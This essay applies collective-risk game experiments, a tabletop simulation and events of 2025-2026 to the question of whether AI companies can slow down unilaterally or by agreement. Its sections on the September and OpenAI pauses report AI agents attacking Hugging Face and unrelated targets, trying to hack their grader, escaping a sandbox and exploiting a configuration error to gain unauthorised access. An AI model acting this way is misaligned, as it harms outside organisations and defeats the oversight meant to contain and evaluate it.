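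If every player contributes a fair share of €20, the group reaches the target and each player is certain to keep €20. The table shows the alternatives for a player who cares only about their own average winnings.

| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Average winnings if nobody pays | Most a player should pay to complete the target | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
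| 90% | €4 | €36 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €4 | 0 of 10 |

The third column comes from comparing paying with refusing. If the probability of loss is p and the group needs x from you, paying leaves you with 40 − x, while refusing leaves you with 40(1 − p) on average. Paying is at least as good on average if x is no more than 40p.

At 10%, then, the groups that failed did better on average by gambling than they would have done by paying €20 each. At 50%, the two choices had the same expected payoff. Failing clearly left players worse off only at 90%, yet half the groups still failed at that level. The game at 90% is another stag hunt, this time with six players. A selfish player should pay a fair share if the others do, but nothing if the others pay nothing, because even €40 from one person would leave the group €80 short.

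Players can also free-ride at 90%. If one player pays nothing and the other five pay €24 each, the group still reaches €120. The five keep €16 each, which is much better than €4, so they have reason to cover for the sixth, who keeps €40. But if two or three players in a group try to free-ride, the group can easily fall short.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a 2018 study that repeated the 90% game, also reports that only about half the groups in the original experiment avoided disaster, even at the highest risk. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which has AI agents play a collective-risk game, also gives one half as the risk at which reaching the target becomes worthwhile.

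That dividing line is at 50% only because a fair share is half of each player's money. If a fair share had been €4, a 10% risk would have been enough to justify paying it. More generally, a payment that completes the target is worthwhile when the risk it removes is larger than the share of your wealth it costs. By this reasoning, Amodei's and Musk's estimates of 10% or more would justify giving up as much as a tenth of what they stand to lose if doing so removed the risk, which a company acting alone usually can't count on.

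A company that refuses to contribute may also gain more than the money it saves. Suppose a player in the 90% game received a bonus for paying nothing, but would lose it along with everything else in a disaster. If the others paid their fair shares, refusing would be the better choice only if the bonus exceeded €160, four times the player's original money. In the 50% game, any bonus would be enough. A prize several times its present worth is plausible for a company that hopes to dominate the market for advanced AI.

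The players also received their money soon afterwards. In later work by Milinski's team, people cooperated less when the reward for success came several weeks later, and less still when it went to future generations, according to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has more reason to act than someone who thinks it is a problem for their grandchildren.

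### Promises and refusals

The students in the original experiment could not talk to each other, but the heads of AI companies can. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) let some groups announce what they intended to pay. The experiment used the same target and a 50% chance of loss, with 240 students in groups of six. A computer made the choices for the first three rounds, so each group had €36 in the account when the students took over. In groups with equal wealth, each player then had €34 left. If everyone kept paying €2 a round, each player would finish with €20 for certain, but if everyone stopped paying, each would finish with €17 on average, so the players had a small reason to continue.

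In the unequal groups, the computer had taken €12 from each of three players and nothing from the other three. The poor players therefore began with €28 and the rich with €40.

| | Groups that succeeded without pledges | Groups that succeeded with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Pledges were not binding, but the players largely kept them. Groups with equal wealth pledged an average of €29.60 for the last three rounds and paid €30. Each cell of the table contains only ten groups, so some of the differences could be due to chance, particularly the one between five and seven successful groups. Across both rows, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without.

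Early contributions mattered too. In the first round in which players could choose, members of groups that later succeeded paid an average of €1.92, compared with €1.25 in groups that failed. In the successful unequal groups, the rich players paid enough to make up for what the computer had taken from the poor. In the unequal groups that failed, the rich didn't pay enough, and the poor refused to make up the difference. When Tavoni and colleagues asked whether the rich should pay more, 90% of the poor players agreed, but only 62% of the rich did.

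Poor players don't always refuse to contribute. *Resource heterogeneity* started participants with between €20 and €60 and found that the poorer ones contributed more than their share. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, a 2023 experiment with the same type of game, also reports disproportionate contributions by the poor. AI companies could easily have a similar dispute over who should slow down. A company that is behind could argue that the leader should go first because it creates the most danger and is best placed to wait, while the leader could argue that everyone should slow down equally.

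Communication seems to work mainly on people already willing to contribute. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a 2020 experiment with groups of three, seven and eleven, in which some players could send each other very simple messages. Groups that could communicate kept investing even when far behind the target. But the committed free riders contributed no more as failure approached, and the groups succeeded because other members made up the shortfall. Larger groups succeeded less often, which is mildly encouraging for an industry with only a few leading companies.

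Players can exploit this willingness to step in. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports an experiment with 630 students in which some groups elected representatives to play a 90% game for them. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives, who held out until fairer players made up the shortfall. Those payments helped the groups reach their targets more often, and the selfish representatives and their voters gained most. A country that wanted its government to bargain over AI in this way might also gain, as long as another country was willing to give way. The tactic would fail if two representatives both held out and nobody else made up the shortfall.

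### When nobody knows how much is enough

All of these players knew the target. In AI, nobody knows how capable a system can become before a catastrophe becomes likely, or how much care developers must take to keep one unlikely. Barrett and Dannenberg found in 2012 that people cooperate about as well when they are unsure how large a loss will be, but that cooperation collapses when they are unsure how much they must do to prevent it.

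Suppose you are one of the players and know that your payment will bring the group to its target and prevent a loss of either €10 or €20, with equal odds. The payment saves you €15 on average, so you have the same reason to make it as if the loss were certain to be €15. But if you don't know what the target is, your payment will probably make no difference, because the group may already have paid enough or may still fall short after you pay.

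Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, measured how much uncertainty about a tipping point groups could tolerate. In their experiment, 500 students played in groups of ten, contributing poker chips towards a threshold. Each player could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip contributed returned €0.05 to each member of the group, and if the group missed the threshold, each member lost €15. Each group had only 100 cheap chips available, so reaching a threshold of 150 also required 50 expensive chips, or five per player.

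When the threshold was uncertain, a computer chose it at random after everyone had paid, with every value in a range equally likely. One more chip then lowered the chance of disaster by 1 divided by the width of the range. With a range of 145 to 155, a chip lowered the chance by 10 percentage points, which was worth €1.50 to its buyer. The €0.05 return brought the total to €1.55. With a range of 140 to 160, the total was only €0.80, less than the €1 the chip cost.

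| Where the threshold could be | Value of one more expensive chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the rest with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
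| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None, though one group reduced the risk by 7% | 18% |

With a range of 140 to 160, the group as a whole was still better off paying. Ten players who bought 16 chips each would have finished with €32 apiece, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. But a player who skipped the six expensive chips while everyone else bought theirs would save €6 and lose only €4.80 on average. This made the game a prisoner's dilemma, whereas with a narrower range it was like a stag hunt. Barrett and Dannenberg calculate that the game changes from one to the other when the range is 15.8 chips wide.

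Pledges were also less reliable when the threshold was very uncertain. Players who knew the threshold mostly used pledges to say what they would do, while players facing a very uncertain one used them mainly to encourage others to pay, and then paid less themselves. A public promise by an AI company may deserve less trust for the same reason, even if the company's leaders are as honest as the students who kept their pledges.

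More research on the danger may not help, at least at first. Narrowing the range from 100–200 to 140–160 removed four-fifths of the uncertainty and still left every group facing certain disaster. Safety tests on AI models may narrow the range very slowly, because a company that finds no danger in a new model learns that the threshold is higher than that model, but not how much higher. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) points out that people who benefit from public confusion can prolong it, so some uncertainty may not shrink at all.

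An AI developer is also worse off because it doesn't know the odds. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, a working paper on an experiment later published in a journal by Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), every group succeeded when the players knew the threshold. Groups generally did worse under uncertainty, especially when players knew neither the threshold nor how likely its possible values were. Early signs of willingness to pay and to share the burden fairly helped here too.

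One thing in Barrett and Dannenberg's formula favours restraint in AI. The width at which cooperation breaks down is the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip (€1 minus the €0.05 that comes back):

15 / (1 − 0.05) = 15.8

Cooperation can survive more uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. If each player stood to lose €100 instead of €15, the limit would be about 105, and even the range of 100 to 200 would be narrow enough. Human extinction would be a far greater loss than any in a laboratory, so in theory fear of it could support cooperation despite enormous uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the loss at €15, so their experiment doesn't show whether a larger loss would have this effect. The formula also assumes that every chip reduces the danger and that nobody takes chips out again, so it doesn't account for leakage.

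### Playing the AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Fernández Domingos and Han, describes a game in which players compete to finish first, which people in climate games never do. About 340 people recruited online completed the game in pairs, and those who were behind tended to choose unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, or split the prize if the two tied. Ordinary earnings were at most 2.4 units a round, and a race lasted nine rounds on average.

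Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which took away everything they had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. With the maximum at 90%, two players would each earn 59 units over nine rounds if both always chose safe development, and about 7 if both always chose unsafe development.

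But a player could win by making a single unsafe move in nine rounds against a rival who was always safe. That player would run only a 10% risk of a setback and earn about 99 units on average, while the rival would earn about 9. This made an occasional unsafe move very tempting, though two players who responded to each other's unsafe moves with their own could end up with almost nothing.

The researchers found no significant difference in how safely people acted when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, although they had predicted that the higher risk would make people safer. People's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the rival's last move. If it was unsafe, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were more than twice as high. This is what one would expect of people in a stag hunt, but the researchers looked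 for the pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that it doesn't prove that one move caused the next.

*Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game in use since 2019, is less controlled but much closer to the real situation. Its players act as governments and AI companies. A game usually has four teams, such as the American and Chinese governments and one large technology company from each country, and a full game takes four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The organisers have invited people with experience of developing or regulating AI. Teams negotiate, fund research and spy on each other, and they can act in secret. A team can win by safely building AI that transforms society as much as farming or the steam engine did, but if any team builds it without enough safety work, everyone may lose.

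Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2025) drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly in only a few of the games. When they did, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the teams had put more work into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources cheated. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing the frontier until the safety research is complete, then continues in secret.

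Companies almost always raced when all research was public. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves, leaving it until the very end or trying to get governments to pay for it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams sometimes negotiated near the end, but under time pressure they usually failed to find terms both countries could accept, and hasty agreements often ended in cheating and conflict.

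Players had the best chance of a good ending when they recognised the problem early, built trust over several simulated years and then agreed on a treaty with strong verification. Some governments that took firm steps on safety early in the game moved on to other goals in later turns. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that the race was very sensitive to who held power in the United States.

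These are facilitators' observations, not results from a controlled experiment, so they can't establish how likely real governments are to cheat. The game may also encourage cheating, because players know it will end that afternoon, they don't have to live with a ruined reputation, and starting a war is more exciting than funding inspectors. On the other hand, the players had no shareholders and couldn't get rich by winning, yet they still found it hard to stop even though they knew everyone could lose. Even when every team kept to an agreement, the facilitator normally had to roll a die to decide whether the AI they eventually built was safe.

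## What happened when AI companies held back alone?

Since 2023, several AI companies have promised to hold back, or have done so, without any binding agreement with their rivals. Unlike the players of *Intelligence Rising*, who could break a treaty without facing consequences after the game, these companies have to live with their promises.

### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for limiting catastrophic risks from its own models. If a model passed a set capability level, for example by knowing enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, Anthropic had to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company would pause. This was a promise of unilateral restraint because it depended on what Anthropic's own models could do.

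Anthropic (2026) has since explained that it hoped the policy would lead its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and other companies to adopt similar policies. It also hoped that when a model crossed one of the thresholds, it could use the evidence to persuade competitors and governments to act. It needed their help most at the highest levels of capability, where it already expected that it might be unable to provide the necessary safeguards alone.

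The first two hopes largely came true. To meet its own rules, Anthropic built classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It turned on this level of protection in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the original policy.

The thresholds were less useful for persuading others, because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models eventually passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that they were safe, but the results didn't show that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway but had only a weak argument for asking others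 to do the same. Barrett and Dannenberg's players were in a similar position when they didn't know the threshold, and their cooperation collapsed.

Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the safeguards for the highest levels began to look unattainable. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting a model's weights from theft. RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies.

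In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains the unconditional promise to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and a few of its commitments depend on what competitors do. Anthropic also committed to publishing safety goals and grading its own progress towards them, though it calls these goals "nonbinding". It will publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, and outside experts will review the reports in some circumstances.

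Anthropic justified the change by appealing to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to strengthen its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic admits in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

That admission invites criticism. A promise to pause is tested only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that happened, so its rivals never found out whether it would have kept its word. A company that abandons its promise because others may not cooperate also gives them less reason to do so.

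Anthropic could have avoided this criticism by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. It says it chose not to because this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The new version is also easier to defend if no company can achieve the highest safeguards alone, since keeping the old promise would then have meant ceasing to compete and leaving the field to less careful developers. But Anthropic was judging its own carefulness and predicting how its rivals would respond to a pause it had never tried.

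### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already allowed for their rivals' behaviour in their rules. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind presented the safeguards in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

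OpenAI starts with its safeguards in place and may loosen them after a rival's release, but Google DeepMind's wording lets it wait for others to put safeguards in place first. If every company waited like this, none would start.

If several companies had clauses like OpenAI's, one careless release could also give a second company grounds to relax its precautions, which might then give a third the same excuse. The industry's standard would drift towards that of its least careful member, even though every company was following its own published rules. OpenAI's extra conditions make this less likely, provided the company applies them strictly when a competitor is taking its customers.

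### Holding back a finished model

Anthropic's restraint with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 differed in that the company had already built the model and only limited who could use it. By Anthropic's assessment, the openly available GLM-5.3 had comparable abilities about five months later.

A company acting alone can restrict a finished model more easily than it can pause development. It gives up sales, but it can still use the model in its own research and so needn't fall behind. The benefit also outlasts the company's lead, because flaws that defenders repair in the meantime stay repaired. But because the company keeps using the model internally, the restriction does little to slow the development of more capable models. If the danger comes from AI systems helping to build more capable ones, a company's internal use of a model matters more than which customers can buy it.

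### The September call to slow down

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

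Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for a general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September 2026. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and had tried to hack the system that graded them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group with greater abilities could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. His other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

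Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have done much with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks that current models are a rich source of evidence, and that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

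Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let embedded evaluators continuously observe how it trains its models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, which he said would require government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to only the first step, which reduces a company's privacy but doesn't require it to slow down.

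Altman agreed the same day. In a reply quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026), he said that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) adds that Altman expected the shift towards safety to have downsides but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American companies. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support, so the heads of three of Anthropic's main competitors had endorsed the idea of slowing down, although none had specified by how much.

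Others doubted that the companies should be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that competition for money makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was leading the race at the time and preparing to go public. A leader has a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down, because that would preserve its lead for longer. Being ahead can also make its offer to slow down more credible in one respect, because a leader that slows down and is overtaken has more to lose than a company already behind.

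David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged the companies to slow down voluntarily. Refusing wouldn't prove that they were insincere about wanting a slowdown, because a company in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma can want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to do it alone. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that slows down alone loses three times as much growth as it would if its rivals slowed down too.

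The challenge is more reasonable when applied to smaller steps. A company can let inspectors in, protect its model weights better or delay a training run by a few weeks without losing its competitive position. If it took none of these steps, outsiders could fairly conclude that it valued speed more than its leaders admitted.

The companies had little reason to expect quick help from Washington. Trump had agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but he also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

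### OpenAI stops again

On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites that summer. In one case they found freely available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Condon counts the pause as OpenAI's second in three months, after one that followed the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in July.

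Later reports give a more specific cause. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI paused after a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, writes that the model got around security safeguards to gain unauthorised access. The two descriptions are compatible, but Reuters' is less alarming because it describes a model using an accidental gap in security rather than overcoming safeguards.

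OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. Reuters reported on 24 October that training had resumed. Some reports said the pause lasted 11 days, but the announcements of its start and end came about four weeks apart. Both figures might be right if OpenAI restarted some time before it said so.

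These halts were more like a seat belt than Anthropic's original promise was. OpenAI's systems had attacked other organisations or escaped the environments meant to contain them, and another incident could have brought OpenAI lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation. Stopping removed much of that risk, whatever Google or Anthropic did. A company can take this kind of precaution without trusting its competitors. But the precaution lasts only until the company has fixed its own problem, and it doesn't reduce the risk from everybody else's systems.

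### Did the industry slow down?

Companies kept releasing new models after September, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In late October, OpenAI was still tied with Anthropic for first place, even though it had just paused its most advanced training for several weeks.

Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate, published a few weeks before the end of November, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. At that rate, six weeks of work produces roughly what twelve weeks would have produced the year before.

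The call to slow down may have had an effect that the evidence can't show. METR compared speeds at two points a year apart, so most of the acceleration could have come before Amodei wrote his essay. Companies usually start work on a model months before releasing it, so a change of plan in September may not show up in public models until the following year. OpenAI's halt may therefore have set it back even though it has stayed at the top.

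It is also impossible to observe how fast AI would have progressed if nobody had called for a slowdown. Progress might have been even faster. Several other things changed in the same months, including OpenAI's halts and the leading American companies' defences against distillation by Chinese rivals. The endorsements don't help to separate these influences, because the companies never named a speed that anyone could check. The record supports only the conclusion that the endorsements did not produce an obvious slowdown within three months.

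### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei announced more concrete measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment than it then had. Alignment means making an AI system behave as people intend. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he was willing to extend it if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

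Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance the frontier to alignment and related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry in his proposals for legislation.

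A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and could spend the six weeks on the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee might expose a false claim made so publicly. Embedded evaluators would be a better check, since Amodei wants them to verify safety commitments and to see models during training as well as after it. An evaluator who knew the original schedule could tell whether Anthropic had delayed anything.

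Part of the delay also serves Anthropic's own interests. If someone stole the weights of its next model, Anthropic would lose an expensive asset to a competitor, so it would benefit from better security even if it cared about no one else. The public would benefit too, because a theft could give a frontier model to someone who had no part in making it safe. A company needs less persuasion to act alone when a precaution that helps the public also helps the company.

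Investors didn't seem alarmed. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company raised $81 billion in its stock market debut. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but it is at least weak evidence against the idea that shareholders will punish any company that slows down.

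### How much time did this buy?

Amodei described six weeks as very substantial, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive because of the pretraining delay. His median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) is only 2–3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

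Both men could be right. A company that postpones a training run by six weeks may lose six weeks of sales of the resulting model, which matters a lot if a rival is two months behind. But its researchers can spend those weeks improving their methods with the models they already have, so much of the progress towards the next generation continues. Lifland's median estimate implies that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only about 5–7% of the six weeks, or two to three days.

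He expects more from the waiting period, provided a company maintains it the whole time AI is rapidly accelerating its own development. His group looks at two milestones: an AI system that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate their work, and one that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Length of the wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
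|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from wide distributions, and the second row is based on the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. The delay to the later milestone can exceed the length of a single wait because a company waits again after each new model. The total delay is less than the sum of the waits, however, because researchers can keep using the previous model while the new one is off limits.

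In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the 14 days so inadequate that he was almost lost for words. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic will go through six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Even if each 14-day wait stopped all progress, the total delay would be only 84 days. Lifland estimates an even shorter delay, but he considers the commitment more than negligible and thinks it gives the company useful practice in slowing down.

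Suppose that safety research is lowering the risk from a transition to very powerful AI by two percentage points a year. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would then lower the risk by two to four points, a four-week delay by about 0.15 points, and a three-day delay by less than 0.02. If moving 100 people to safety work raised the yearly reduction from 2 points to 2.2, it would lower the risk by an extra 0.2 points after a year, more than the four-week delay would. These inputs are invented, but they suggest that the transfer of staff, which attracted less attention than the delay, could matter more.

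All of Lifland's figures also depend on what other companies do. If Anthropic waits 14 days after each new model and an equally advanced competitor doesn't, the competitor may reach the milestones on its original schedule. The estimates best describe the effect of slowing the leading company, but in late 2026 no company was clearly ahead.

Häggström wants a more drastic response. He imagines someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He compared Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50 after the September essay, but changed this to 85 after the November one. He thinks the driver must stop the car. Like Bengio's foggy mountain road, the comparison doesn't account for whether other companies would also slow down.

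Lifland agrees with Häggström that the risk can't become very small without a much longer slowdown. He thinks making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the slowdown would have to include other countries. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

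### Does a good example spread?

Amodei has another reason for acting alone, which he calls the "race to the top" and which doesn't depend on how many days a measure gains. A company that develops safer methods can publish them for others to copy. If its good practices help it attract employees and customers, competitors have to match those practices to keep up. In the terms used earlier, he is claiming that responsible behaviour produces negative leakage, because rivals respond by taking more care.

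Amodei says this works partly through recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes apply the same kind of pressure.

This could be more valuable than dropping out. In the earlier example of four developers with a 5% risk each, the total risk fell from 18.5% to 14.3% when one stopped and the others didn't react. The total would fall by the same amount if that developer stayed and its example persuaded all four to reduce their risk to about 3.8% each. A company that could cut every developer's risk by about a quarter would therefore do as much good by staying as by leaving.

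The history offers some support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months, and on the day Amodei's September essay appeared, OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. No law required either step. Still, it is hard to know how much of this was imitation. In the reply that Reece quotes, Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for several weeks, so the same incidents may have pushed both companies in the same direction.

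The precautions that spread were also fairly easy to adopt. A company can publish a framework or invite inspectors without delaying its next model. Anthropic's competitors copied its framework without committing to pause in all circumstances, and Anthropic eventually gave up that commitment itself. Giving up a precaution can also influence other companies. If the company best known for caution concludes that it can't keep a promise, its competitors have a ready excuse for not making one.

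Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes a broader objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Anthropic competes to build the most capable AI as well as the safest, and its rivals respond to both. If the industry's best safety practices are still far from good enough, as he believes, then faster progress everywhere is a lot to accept in return for spreading them. Gan's scenario illustrates the possible harm. A fourth racing company raises the chance of catastrophe there from 75% to 81%, so it would have to make the others considerably safer just to offset the risk it adds.

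Amodei writes that a company has more influence on others when it leads, but acknowledges that leading also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz argues that if a company can set a good example from second place, it needs a stronger reason to fight for first. He also suspects that recruitment is a distorted signal, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about its safety practices.

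The November delay is a better test of Amodei's theory than the earlier examples, because a rival that copied it would have to give up time. OpenAI responded within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proposed shared safety standards as a starting point. Lotz noted that both companies had acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Under shared standards, the whole industry would give up time, whereas a company that matched Anthropic's six-week delay would do so without knowing whether anyone else would follow.

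## What could bind all the companies in one country?

Shared standards of the kind OpenAI proposed would spare a company from slowing down alone, but only if every company had to keep to them. A company may resist because it distrusts its rivals' promises, hopes to free-ride on their safety work, or wants the rewards of finishing first so badly that it would refuse a deal even if it knew everyone else would honour it. The proposals differ mainly in which of these obstacles they remove.

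### Promises that depend on other promises

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back that takes effect only if named rivals hold back too. In an assurance contract, several parties make such promises together, and each is bound only if enough of the others sign. Crowdfunding sites often work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

Suppose four AI companies are considering a six-month pause. Pausing costs a company 10 in lost business. Each company that pauses also makes the world safer, which is worth 8 to each of the four companies, including the one that pauses.

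| Companies that pause | Payoff to each that pauses | Payoff to each that carries on |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −2 | 8 |
| Two | 6 | 16 |
| Three | 14 | 24 |
| Four | 22 | – |

Whatever the others do, a company gains 2 by carrying on. Without a contract, therefore, nobody pauses and all four get 0.

Now suppose the four companies can sign a contract to pause that takes effect only if all of them sign. A company that refuses gets 0, because its refusal releases the others. A company that signs gets 22 if the rest sign and 0 if they don't, so it risks nothing by signing. No company has to fear pausing alone, and none can free-ride on the others' pause. If three signatures were enough, each company would want to be the one that stayed out, because it would get 24 instead of 22.

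The drawback is that any company can block the pause. A company has no reason to sign if it thinks the danger is imaginary, or if it expects to win the race and values its chances at more than 22. The contract must also be enforceable, because each company could still gain 2 by secretly carrying on once the pause begins. Someone has to be able to catch cheats and penalize them by more than that.

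### Appendix A

Anthropic has made conditional commitments without asking anyone else to sign them. They appear in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the framework that used to contain its promise to pause. Two of them could require a delay, and both apply to "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

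| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and to delay until it can |
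| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic would have no lead to use up, and a single careless competitor releases it from matching the others. Yet people who fear a race worry most about this situation. Anthropic does write that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

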